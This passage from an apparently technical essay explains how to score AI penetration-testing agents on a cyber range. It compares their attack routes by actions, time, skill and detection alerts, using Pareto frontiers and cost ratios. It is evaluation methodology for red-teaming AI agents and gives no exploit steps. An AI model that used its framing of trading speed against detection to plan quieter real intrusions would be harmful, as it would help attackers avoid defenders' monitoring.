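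An overhead on every *action* can change the order. Route Q is 36 minutes faster than P but has one more action, so P becomes the fastest route once each action carries more than 36 extra minutes. The time weight is then partly a count of actions. If the routes took 60 and 24 seconds instead of minutes, more than 36 seconds of model response time per action would change the order in the same way, which is another reason to use the tool clock.

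Erdem's 400 runs contain a real example of a large fixed overhead. All four models reached their first exploit after about 30 seconds, although some found a database flaw in a website and others found a file of login details. Erdem attributes most of that time to model responses and the opening scans. If two exploits took 5 and 10 seconds, an overhead of 25 seconds would reduce the ratio of their times from 2 to 35 ÷ 30 = 1.17.

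Some fixed costs do belong in the ratio. If every route to the goal starts with the same slow action, a real attacker also has to spend that time, so 1.43 is the correct figure for X. The evaluator should leave out only the fixed costs that come from the test set-up.

### How wrong the weights must be

Edge weights for time, difficulty and noise are all estimates. An evaluator can test how sensitive a ranking is to errors in them by dividing the higher of two agents' route costs by the lower. The result is the factor by which the evaluator must have misjudged one route relative to the other for the agents to tie.

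| Pair | Actions | Time | Difficulty | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| X and Z | 2 | 1.67 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Y and Z | 1.33 | 4.17 | 1.5 | 6 |

It would take a 2.5-fold error to erase Y's lead over X on time, which is unlikely for actions that the evaluator has timed with scripts. A 1.5-fold error would erase X's lead over Y on noise, and a different set of detection rules could easily produce an error that large. The margin on difficulty is also only 1.5-fold. If the evaluator had derived the weights from SOLVE+ ratings, rating every step of route P half a point too high would multiply its cost by about 1.65 and put X and Y in the wrong order.

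Action counts have no measurement error, but they depend on how actions are divided. Splitting one of Q's actions into two would bring Y level with Z, and splitting one of P's would bring X level with Y.

If the evaluator overestimated one route and underestimated the other, each estimate has to be off by only the square root of the factor, which is 1.58 for X and Y on time and 1.22 on noise. An error on a single edge has to be larger. If only the estimate for the second action on route P were wrong, that action would have to take 4 minutes instead of 40 for X to tie with Y on time.

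When two routes share edges, the evaluator should leave those edges out before dividing, because an error on a shared edge affects both agents equally. If P and Q began with the same 60-minute action, their totals would be 120 and 84 minutes, and the simple test would give 1.43. But the parts that differ would still take 60 and 24 minutes, so the evaluator's estimates for those parts would have to be wrong by a factor of 2.5 before the ranking could change.

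An evaluator who knows roughly how large the errors are can turn the factor into a probability. Suppose the errors in the logarithms of the two routes' costs are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 1.3. Y is then truly faster than X with a probability of about 99%, but X is truly quieter than Y with a probability of only 86%. With errors of that size, the evaluator should report Y's advantage in speed as a finding and X's advantage in quietness as a tendency.

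*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* includes a test of this kind for defenders. Each defender had two hours to stop an automated attacker on a 37-machine network by isolating machines or switching them off. The score added the damage from the attack to the cost of making machines unavailable. The table gives the average costs against an attacker that explored widely, with simulated users active:

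| Defender | Attack cost | Defence cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with false alarms | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 |

The trained agent ranked best of the four defenders on attack cost alone and doing nothing ranked worst, while ranking them on defence cost alone exactly reversed the order. The agent trained with false alarms had the lowest total cost. According to these averages, it would stay ahead of doing nothing until the weight on attack damage fell by about 29%. Against an attacker that headed straight for its target, doing nothing had the lowest total, so the best defender depended on the attacker as well as on the weights.

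### Security decisions under different criteria

*Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) compared language models' defensive security decisions with those of an optimiser on seven attack scenarios, including ransomware and an attack on an industrial plant. Given an attack graph and a budget, each model chose which security controls to buy. No model attacked anything or picked an attack route. Each of the seven graphs had three or four budgets, making 27 cases in total.

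Malacaria and Zhang calculated each choice's formal risk, the attacker's chance of success on the best remaining path, and asked a panel of four language models to grade each choice from "very bad" (1) to "excellent" (6). Claude's choices were the closest to the optimum on formal risk, but the panel gave Claude the lowest average grade of the four models, 4.29 against 4.51 to 4.63 for the others. The disagreement came almost entirely from the three largest graphs.

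Changing the panel's instructions also changed the order. Under the first version, the panel gave grades based on risk reduction. Under the other two, it considered the controls' effectiveness, value for money and coverage of attack paths, giving grades in one and numbers in the other. "Greedy" is a simple rule of buying the most effective controls regardless of where they act.

| Choice made by | Risk reduction, grades | Other criteria, grades | Other criteria, numbers |
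|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | 4.82 | 4.59 | 4.74 |
| Gemini | 4.63 | 4.65 | 4.81 |
| Claude | 4.29 | 4.28 | 4.46 |
| Greedy | 3.55 | 3.92 | 4.55 |

The choices are the same in every version, but Gemini overtakes the optimiser in the two later ones, and Greedy overtakes Claude in the last.

The four ratios for X, Y and Z are all correct and measure different things. In the first version, however, Malacaria and Zhang asked the panel to judge the same risk that they had calculated, so the panel was probably wrong on the large graphs. They suspect that it relied on shallow cues on those graphs. When they labelled a deliberately poor choice "optimal defender", its average grade rose from 1.76 to 3.44. An evaluator who uses language models to estimate edge weights should therefore hide which agent took which route.

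The models also chose using only high, medium and low labels, while the optimiser used probabilities that Malacaria and Zhang converted from those labels. An intrusion agent is in a similar position if the evaluator scores it on noise without telling it.

### Choosing the weight before the runs

The right weight depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Weight |
|---|---|
| Does the agent find short attacks? | Actions |
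| How much faster could the attack have been? | Time |
| Does the agent find the easy way in? | Difficulty |
| How much more visible was the attack than it had to be? | Noise |

Time matters to a defender planning a response. A defender who sees only X's one-hour run may think an hour is enough time to react, but a ratio of 2.5 means another attacker could finish in 24 minutes. Difficulty helps a company decide what to fix first, and noise matters if people monitor the real target.

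Actions are the easiest to count, but counting them misses many improvements in security. *Threat Modelling in Internet of Things (IoT) Environment Using Dynamic Attack Graphs* (2023) notes that countermeasures can make a network safer without lengthening the shortest attack path, and that an attacker's skills may favour a different path anyway. If the owner of the example network doubled the time and expertise that P's second action needs, the ratios based on action counts wouldn't change.

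The evaluator should choose the weight before the first run, because anyone who has seen the results can pick a weight that favours a particular agent. The developer of X could publish the action counts, the developer of Y the times and the developer of Z the alerts, and all three could truthfully claim to have the most efficient agent. Even if the three agents were equally good and their rankings under four independent weights were random, each would have a 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80%, chance of coming first on at least one weight.

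A written plan should state the main weight and its unit, what counts as one action, which overheads to leave out and how large a factor between two agents counts as a real difference. It should also include the agents' instructions, which should mention the weight. The other weights can appear in the results as secondary figures. *From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) recommends that evaluations of penetration-testing agents report at least the total running time and cost of each run, because agents with similar results can differ greatly in both.

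Even on a range with no planted route, such as AISI's Zero Energy, the plan can specify the unit and the measurement method. People who haven't seen the agents' results can measure the edges afterwards.

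## Comparing agents on several weights at once

A company may want to know whether an agent can get in quickly without setting off many alerts, but it can't tell from the time ratio or the noise ratio alone. Agents are also starting to have to trade speed against detection risk. *When LLMs Team Up* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack framework that limits tokens, time and detection risk, and ranks plans within those limits by a weighted sum.

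An overall verdict requires deciding how much of one cost is worth how much of another, unless one route is better whatever the decision.

### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

One route dominates another if it is better on at least one weight and at least as good on all the others. An attacker who cares only about these weights has no reason to take a dominated route. The routes that no other route dominates form the Pareto frontier.

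All three routes of the example network are on the frontier. P needs fewer actions than Q and raises fewer alerts, but it takes more minutes and more expert hours. R needs fewer expert hours and raises fewer alerts than either, but it takes more actions and more minutes. All three also stay on the frontier if the evaluator compares only minutes and alerts, because each slower route raises fewer alerts. Q takes 24 minutes and raises 12 alerts, P takes 60 minutes and raises 8, and R takes 100 minutes and raises 2.

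Suppose a fourth agent, W, finds a route that the reference graph lacked. The route has 5 actions, takes 40 minutes and 8 expert hours, and raises 16 alerts. Q is better on all four weights, so it dominates W's route, and adding that route to the graph does not change the frontier. W still ranks fairly well on some individual weights. For example, it is second of four on time, ahead of X and Z, the agents that took P and R.

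### Finding the frontier step by step

Dijkstra's algorithm keeps only the cheapest way to reach each node. With several weights, the fastest way to a node may also be the noisiest, so the search has to keep every undominated partial route:

1. Begin with one partial route at the start node, with a cost of zero on every weight.
2. Take a partial route from the waiting list and extend it by each available action, adding up each weight separately.
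3. Compare each new partial route with those already kept at the same node. Discard it if one of them dominates it or has identical costs. Otherwise keep it, add it to the waiting list and discard any that it dominates.
4. Stop when the waiting list is empty. The routes kept at the goal are the frontier.

In this invented example, the attacker can reach a middle node, M, by action a, b or c, and can get from M to the goal by action d (5 minutes, 5 alerts) or e (20 minutes, 1 alert).

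| Node | Partial route | Minutes | Alerts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | a | 10 | 6 | Keep |
| M | b | 30 | 1 | Keep |
| M | c | 35 | 4 | Discard, because b is better on both |
| Goal | a, d | 15 | 11 | Keep |
| Goal | a, e | 30 | 7 | Keep |
| Goal | b, d | 35 | 6 | Keep |
| Goal | b, e | 50 | 2 | Keep |

A search for the fastest route would have kept only a at M and lost the two quietest routes. Discarding c is safe because d and e add the same minutes and alerts however the attacker reached M, so a route through c is always worse than the same route through b. According to *Multi-objective minmax robust combinatorial optimization with cardinality-constrained uncertainty* (2017), this property of additive weights is important in the proof of Martins' algorithm, a standard 1984 method of this kind.

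The weights along a route don't have to be summed, as long as extending two partial routes in the same way can't reverse their order. Copae, Soltani and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) build their method on this condition in *Attack-Defense Trees with Offensive and Defensive Attributes*. The condition holds for probabilities, which multiply, and for skill, where a route is as demanding as its hardest step. An evaluator could therefore put minutes and the hardest step's grade on the same frontier.

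If actions need several things at once, the search has to compare sets of things the attacker holds instead of single nodes. A lower-cost partial route can then rule out a higher-cost one only if it leaves the attacker holding at least as much. *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2023) gives an example in which one step in the sabotage of a factory costs 3 and does no damage by itself, so doing nothing appears to dominate it. Combined with a break-in that costs 2, however, the step leads to $310,000 of damage, the most that any attack in the example can do. The paper's search method therefore also records whether the attacker has achieved each intermediate goal.

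A further check saves a lot of work by ruling out partial routes early. *Asynchronous Parallel Search for Exact Multi-Objective Shortest Paths with Versioned Frontier Snapshots* (2026) first runs Dijkstra's algorithm backwards from the goal, once for each weight, to find the lowest possible remaining total from every node. Suppose a partial route has taken 28 minutes and raised 9 alerts, and the rest must add at least 4 minutes and 3 alerts. The complete route will then take at least 32 minutes and raise at least 12 alerts. If the search has already found a complete route with 15 minutes and 11 alerts, it can drop the partial route at once.

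### How large the frontier gets

In the worst case, the frontier grows exponentially. Suppose an attack has ten stages, each with a choice between a slow, silent action and an instant, noisy one. The attacker chooses between 1 minute and 1 alert at the first stage, 2 minutes and 2 alerts at the second, 4 and 4 at the third, and so on. Minutes and alerts add up to 1,023 on every route, so each minute saved adds one alert. The graph has only 20 edges, but all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 routes are undominated. *Tree-Deletion Pruning in Label-Correcting Algorithms for the Multiobjective Shortest Path Problem* (Bökler and Mutzel, 2016) describes exponential size as long known.

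This example needs edge values that double at every stage. With two weights whose values are small whole numbers, the frontier stays small because it can hold only one distinct pair of totals for each number of alerts. If no useful route raises more than 12 alerts, the frontier has at most 13 pairs.

Published attack trees have had small frontiers. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga analysed a sensor network that tracks giant pandas, where an attacker can combine 22 basic steps in about 4 million ways. Only a few combinations were undominated when every step was certain to succeed, and 31 were undominated when steps could fail. Their method found the frontier in 0.044 seconds when success was certain, compared with 34 hours for checking every combination. In a second case, an attack on a data server, the frontier had five attacks, not counting the option of doing nothing.

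Uncertain steps enlarge the frontier because a backup attempt can raise the chance of success. Suppose either of two steps would be enough, and each has a cost of 1. If both are certain to work, trying the second only adds cost. If each independently works half the time, trying one gives a 50% chance of success at a cost of 1, and trying both gives 75% at a cost of 2, so both options are on the frontier.

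Copae and colleagues looked at a bank theft in which the defender can buy countermeasures. The frontier has three points:

| Defender's spending | Cost of the cheapest remaining attack |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80 |
| 20 | 90 |
| 50 | 140 |

An earlier analysis of the same tree gave only the last attack cost, 140, which applies when the defender has an unlimited budget. Copae and colleagues also ran a simpler method that counts one phishing step twice, once for the username it yields and once for the password. This method gave (0, 90), (30, 150) and (50, 165), so counting a shared step twice distorts a whole frontier as well as a single reference cost.

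These results are encouraging for cyber ranges of similar size, but they only partly apply. The studies weigh an attacker's cost against damage or a defender's spending, and none uses four attacker costs at once.

### Weighted sums

With the frontier known, the evaluator can look for a verdict. The most familiar way is to convert all costs to one unit and add them up. Suppose a security firm pays $2 for each minute of an agent's time, and its client spends $10 investigating each alert. The routes then cost:

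| Route | Time | Alerts | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $120 | $80 | $200 | 1.19 |
| Q | $48 | $120 | $168 | 1 |
| R | $200 | $20 | $220 | 1.31 |

Each edge now has a single weight, in dollars, and Dijkstra's algorithm works as before. Salzman, Hernández Ulloa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Search*, explain that this approach requires reliable information in advance about which trade-offs are acceptable, which is often missing. The firm has this information because both costs are billed in money, but an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous an agent is has no such prices to use.

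If the evaluator adds time to alerts without choosing an exchange rate, the unit of time sets the rate, and here it decides the winner. With time in minutes, one alert counts as much as one minute, and Q wins with 24 + 12 = 36. With time in hours, one alert counts as much as one hour, and R wins with 1.67 + 2 = 3.67.

A weighted sum can also miss a good route whatever the weight. If an alert counts as *v* minutes, the totals are 60 + 8*v* for P, 24 + 12*v* for Q and 100 + 2*v* for R. P has a lower total than Q only if *v* is more than 9, and a lower total than R only if *v* is less than about 6.7. P therefore never has the lowest total, although neither Q nor R dominates it. Q has the lowest total when *v* is less than 7.6, and R does when *v* is more than 7.6.

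This is because a mixture of Q and R does better than P on average. An attacker who takes Q in 60% of attacks and R in the other 40% averages 8 alerts, the same as P, but 54.4 minutes instead of 60. But a single attack has to use one route, so an attacker who has one attempt and can risk 8 alerts but not 12 should take P.

*A bi-criteria path planning algorithm for robotics applications* (Clawson, Ding and colleagues, 2015) describes this drawback for a ground robot that has to balance distance against exposure to enemy threats. Weighted averages with positive weights always give an undominated path, but they find only the paths on the convex parts of the frontier. In the example, P would be on a convex part if it took less than 54.4 minutes.

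### Limits

A limit on one weight can select P. If the evaluator allows at most 8 alerts and minimises time, Q is out, and P is the fastest route left. The reference cost is then 60 minutes. Each range of limits gives a different reference:

| Alert limit | Fastest allowed route | X (route P) | Y (route Q) | Z (route R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to just under 8 | R, 100 minutes | Over the limit | Over the limit | 1 |
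| 8 to just under 12 | P, 60 minutes | 1 | Over the limit | 1.67 |
| 12 or more | Q, 24 minutes | 2.5 | 1 | 4.17 |

Every route on a two-weight frontier minimizes one weight under some limit on the other. Limits are also easier to justify than exchange rates between weights, because a defender can often say how many alerts would trigger an investigation but probably not how many minutes an attacker would give up to avoid one alert.

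Clawson and colleagues find the reference with a search that stores, for each node and budget level, the lowest total of the main weight among paths that reach the node within that budget. For an attack graph, the main weight could be minutes and the budgeted weight could be alerts. Computation grows in proportion to the number of budget levels, so coarse levels save time. However, the method rounds each edge's budgeted weight up to a whole level, which can exclude a route that is within the limit. For example, each action on route R raises 0.5 alerts on average. If the levels are whole alerts, rounding increases R's total from 2 to 4, and a limit of 3 would wrongly exclude it. Using levels of half an alert avoids this error.

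The evaluator has to decide whether the limit applies to the route's average or to each run. P raises 8 alerts on average, but if the number of alerts per run follows a Poisson distribution, about 41% of runs along P raise more than 8. The average is fairer for judging the choice of route. To judge whether a defender would have noticed, the evaluator should apply the limit to each run and count any run that exceeds it as a failure in the success rate.

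The main weakness of a limit is its sharp cutoff. An agent whose route averages 8.1 alerts is disqualified while one averaging 8.0 gets a perfect score, even though the difference may be smaller than the measurement error. Publishing results for two or three limits shows whether the outcome depends on the exact number.

### Ranking the weights in strict order

The evaluator can instead rank the weights by importance and use each one only to break ties on those before it. If alerts come first and minutes second, R wins on alerts alone, so the minutes don't affect the result. If actions come first, P wins.

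Strict ordering compares routes on the first weight and uses the second only to break ties. It needs no exchange rate between the weights, but it is equivalent to setting an infinite one. If alerts come first, a route with 2.0 alerts and 100 minutes beats one with 2.1 alerts and 10 minutes. Measured values rarely tie exactly, so the second weight would hardly ever count. Strict ordering therefore works best when the first weight has only a few levels. For example, an evaluator might first require the lowest possible grade for the hardest step, then choose the fastest route that achieves it.

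Treating close values as ties sounds like a natural repair, but it can produce a circle. Suppose three routes raise 10, 10.8 and 11.6 alerts and take 60, 50 and 40 minutes, and a difference of up to 10% counts as a tie:

- The second route ties with the first on alerts and is faster, so it wins.
- The third route ties with the second and is faster, so it wins.
- The first route is clearly quieter than the third, so it wins.

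Measuring the tolerance from the lowest value removes the circular ranking. Routes with up to 11 alerts then count as equally quiet, and the second route wins because it is the fastest of them. But this is the same as setting a limit 10% above the minimum.

### The best value on every weight

Dividing an agent's total on each weight by the best value for that weight, then averaging the results, can compare the agent with a combination of values that no route achieves. On the example network, no route has all four best values, which are 2 actions (route P), 24 minutes (Q), 4 expert hours (R) and 2 alerts (R).

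Averaging each agent's four single-weight ratios gives 2.44 for X, 2.5 for Y and 2.04 for Z. A reader who knows that the best cost ratio is 1 would conclude that every agent's route had at least twice the necessary total weight, although all three routes are undominated. No route on this network averages below 2.04. That minimum depends on how sharply the weights conflict, so the averages also can't be compared between networks.

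The geometric mean ranks the agents differently: Z (1.70), Y (1.92), X (2.18). As when pooling networks, its ranking doesn't depend on the reference values. But it also assumes a trade-off, in which halving the alerts exactly offsets doubling the time. That may be reasonable, but the evaluator should state it. Both means also double-count if two of the weights measure nearly the same thing.

The set of best values is still useful as a lower bound. Salzman and colleagues call it the ideal point, and almost all the search methods they survey use it, as in the check on remaining costs above.

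### The ratio to the frontier

A fairer reference is a route that exists. The evaluator compares the agent with each route on the frontier, notes the agent's worst ratio over all the weights, and then takes the smallest of these results:

**ratio to the frontier = smallest, over frontier routes, of the largest, over weights, of (agent's cost ÷ frontier route's cost)**

For agent W, with costs of 5, 40, 8 and 16, the calculation is:

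| Compared with | Actions | Minutes | Expert hours | Alerts | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2.5 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Q | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| R | 1.25 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

W's smallest worst ratio is 1.67, against Q, so its route is within a factor of 1.67 of Q on every weight. X, Y and Z score 1 because each took a frontier route.

The row for Q also shows that W's cost was at least 1.33 times Q's on every weight, so at least a quarter of W's cost was avoidable, whichever weight matters most. W would need to cut all its costs by 40% to match Q on every weight, but only by slightly more than a quarter to no longer be dominated.

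The score handles routes that raise no alerts better than a noise ratio does. If R raised none, W's ratio to R on alerts would be infinite, but the evaluator would still take the smaller result from Q. If the agent's route and the frontier route both total zero on a weight, the ratio for that weight should count as 1.

Suppose an agent finds a new route with 3 actions, 70 minutes, 5 expert hours and 3 alerts. None of P, Q and R dominates it, but its ratio to the existing frontier is 1.5, because it needs 1.5 times as many actions as P and raises 1.5 times as many alerts as R. The evaluator should therefore check for dominance before scoring the route. Once someone has confirmed that the route works and added it to the frontier, the agent scores 1.

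The evaluator should also score each run before averaging. An agent that takes Q in 11 runs out of 20 and R in the other 9 averages 58.2 minutes and 7.5 alerts, which is better than P on both. Scoring these averages on those two weights would give a ratio of 0.97 and wrongly suggest that a route is missing.

### Where the measure comes from

The calculation is a version of the multiplicative epsilon indicator, which optimisation researchers use to compare sets of solutions. *A Pareto-metaheuristic for a bi-objective winner determination problem* (2012) gives the formula and credits it to *Performance Assessment of Multiobjective Optimizers*, by Zitzler, Thiele and colleagues (2003). The original indicator measures how well a set covers the whole frontier, so it takes the largest result over the frontier routes, whereas the ratio above takes the smallest. Applied to one agent with one route,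 the original gives 4 for X, 6 for Y, 4.17 for Z and 8 for W. These are each agent's worst single-weight ratios, because the largest result always comes from comparing the agent's route with the best value on some weight. A single route can't cover a whole frontier, so the smallest result is the right one for scoring it.

Earlier work has also compared a single solution with its nearest rival. Salzman and colleagues define a "dominance factor" between two paths, which is the worst ratio minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. W's dominance factor over Q is 0.67. *MOON-RL* (2026) scores each of its solutions by finding the worst difference from each baseline solution and taking the smallest of these. This is the same procedure with subtraction instead of division.

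Subtraction is the more common choice, according to *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021), but it suits attack costs badly because differences, unlike ratios, depend on the units. W exceeds Q by 2 actions, 16 minutes, 2 expert hours and 4 alerts. The worst difference is the 16 minutes, but if the evaluator records time in hours, it becomes 0.27 and the worst difference is the 4 alerts.

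Cost ratios change if the evaluator adds a constant to the costs. *Heuristic Rectangle Splitting* (2017) converts every objective to a scale from 1 to 2 before calculating the indicator, which makes different problems easier to compare. On such a scale, the noisiest frontier route always scores twice as high as the quietest. Q raises six times as many alerts as R, and the conversion would reduce that ratio to 2. Costs with a true zero, such as minutes and alerts, don't need the conversion.

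The set version is useful for testing whether an agent can adapt to different instructions. An evaluator could run the same agent with instructions such as "be quick" and "be quiet". If its runs cover P, Q and R, the original indicator is 1. If they cover only P and Q, the indicator is 4, because P, the closer of the two to R, raises four times as many alerts as R.

Both versions depend on one weight of one route, a weakness that *How to Evaluate Solutions in Pareto-based Search-Based Software Engineering?* (2020) points out. Suppose agent V takes route Q but needs two extra actions that add no measurable time, skill or noise. Its totals on the four weights are 5, 24, 6 and 12. It also scores 1.67, although it is better than W on three weights and equal on the fourth. Publishing all four ratios to the nearest frontier route shows the difference, because V's are 1.67, 1, 1 and 1.

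### Hypervolume

The other common measure, hypervolume, uses every weight. The evaluator picks a bad reference point, such as 120 minutes and 20 alerts, and measures the region of outcomes that are worse than the agent's but no worse than that point. With two weights the region is a rectangle, and a larger area is better. X's area is (120 − 60) × (20 − 8) = 720.

The result depends on the reference point:

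| Reference point | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes, 12 alerts | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 120 minutes, 20 alerts | 720 | 768 | 360 | 320 |
| 200 minutes, 20 alerts | 1,680 | 1,408 | 1,800 | 640 |

X scores highest with the first point, Y with the second and Z with the third. The first point combines the worst value of each weight on the frontier. It is known as the nadir point, and *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) uses it. But Y and Z score zero with this point because each is the worst frontier route on one of the two weights, so the score doesn't distinguish them from W.

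Auger, Bader and colleagues note in *Articulating User Preferences in Many-Objective Problems by Sampling the Weighted Hypervolume* that hypervolume always introduces a specific preference between objectives. When each agent has one route, that preference is hard to see and easy to manipulate. The ratio to the frontier doesn't require choosing a reference point, as hypervolume does.

Hypervolume makes more sense for a set of routes. *Heuristic Rectangle Splitting* describes it as a roughly average-case measure and the epsilon indicator as a worst-case one. An evaluator who tests an agent under several instructions could report both, fixing the reference point for hypervolume before the first run.

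### When almost every route is undominated

The ratio to the frontier has an obvious limitation: it gave X, Y and Z the same score. With more weights this happens more often, because a route only has to be good at one thing to avoid being dominated. If ten routes have random costs that are independent on every weight, the average number of undominated routes is:

| Number of weights | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
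|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated routes out of 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 9.7 |

With eight weights, nearly every agent would get a perfect score.

Road networks show the same growth. Peer, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Evaluation Gap*, computed frontiers for 100 pairs of places on a map of New York. With distance and travel time as the two objectives, the median frontier had 94 paths. It had 9,291 with three objectives, 47,458 with four and 69,567 with five. The last two medians are probably too low because they leave out the searches that hit the 24-hour time limit, 31 with four objectives and 40 with five.

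The size of the frontier also depends on how closely the weights are correlated. Distance and travel time have a correlation of 0.96 on that map, which keeps the first frontier small. On a German road network with ten objectives, several of them closely correlated, the median frontier size was only 2,734, although that network is also much smaller. Weights on an attack graph are probably correlated too, since a route with more actions tends to take longer and raise more alerts.

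An evaluator can therefore keep the score useful by choosing few weights, usually two or three, and leaving out any that are closely correlated with another. The list must be final before the runs, because a weight added later can make any poorly scoring agent look good. If W's developer could add log lines as a fifth weight and W's route produced the fewest, no route would dominate it and its score would improve from 1.67 to 1.

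Small differences can also put a route on the frontier by accident. Salzman and colleagues describe approximate frontiers, where one route can replace another if it is no more than a set percentage worse on any weight. With a tolerance of 50%, Q can replace P, because it needs 1.5 times as many actions, raises 1.5 times as many alerts and is better on the other two weights. R has to stay on the frontier, because Q raises six times as many alerts as R. Noise measurements can easily be off by a factor of 1.5, so on minutes and alerts alone the evaluator can't be sure that P belongs on the frontier.

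Even with few weights, the score can't and shouldn't determine whether Q or R is better. It separates the cost of a bad route from the cost of a different priority. W's score of 1.67 reflects waste under any priorities that depend on these four weights. The gap between Y and Z reflects what the attacker wants, so an evaluator who needs a winner has to set a limit or an exchange rate and explain why.

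### A results table

The following table shows the ratio to the frontier and the time ratio among routes with at most 8 alerts. It lists costs and cost ratios in the order actions, minutes, expert hours, alerts.

| Agent | Successful runs | Route costs | Single-weight cost ratios | Dominating route | Ratio to the frontier | Time ratio with at most 8 alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 of 1 | 2, 60, 9, 8 | 1, 2.5, 2.25, 4 | None | 1 | 1 |
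| Y | 1 of 1 | 3, 24, 6, 12 | 1.5, 1, 1.5, 6 | None | 1 | Over the limit |
| Z | 1 of 1 | 4, 100, 4, 2 | 2, 4.17, 1, 1 | None | 1 | 1.67 |
| W | 1 of 1 | 5, 40, 8, 16 | 2.5, 1.67, 2, 8 | Q | 1.67 | Over the limit |

The route costs matter most to other researchers, who can use them to apply a different limit or exchange rate without repeating the runs. To do this, they also need the costs of every frontier route, including any that no agent took. If the evaluation covers several networks, the evaluator should publish one such table for each and report the geometric mean of the ratios to the frontier next to the success rate.
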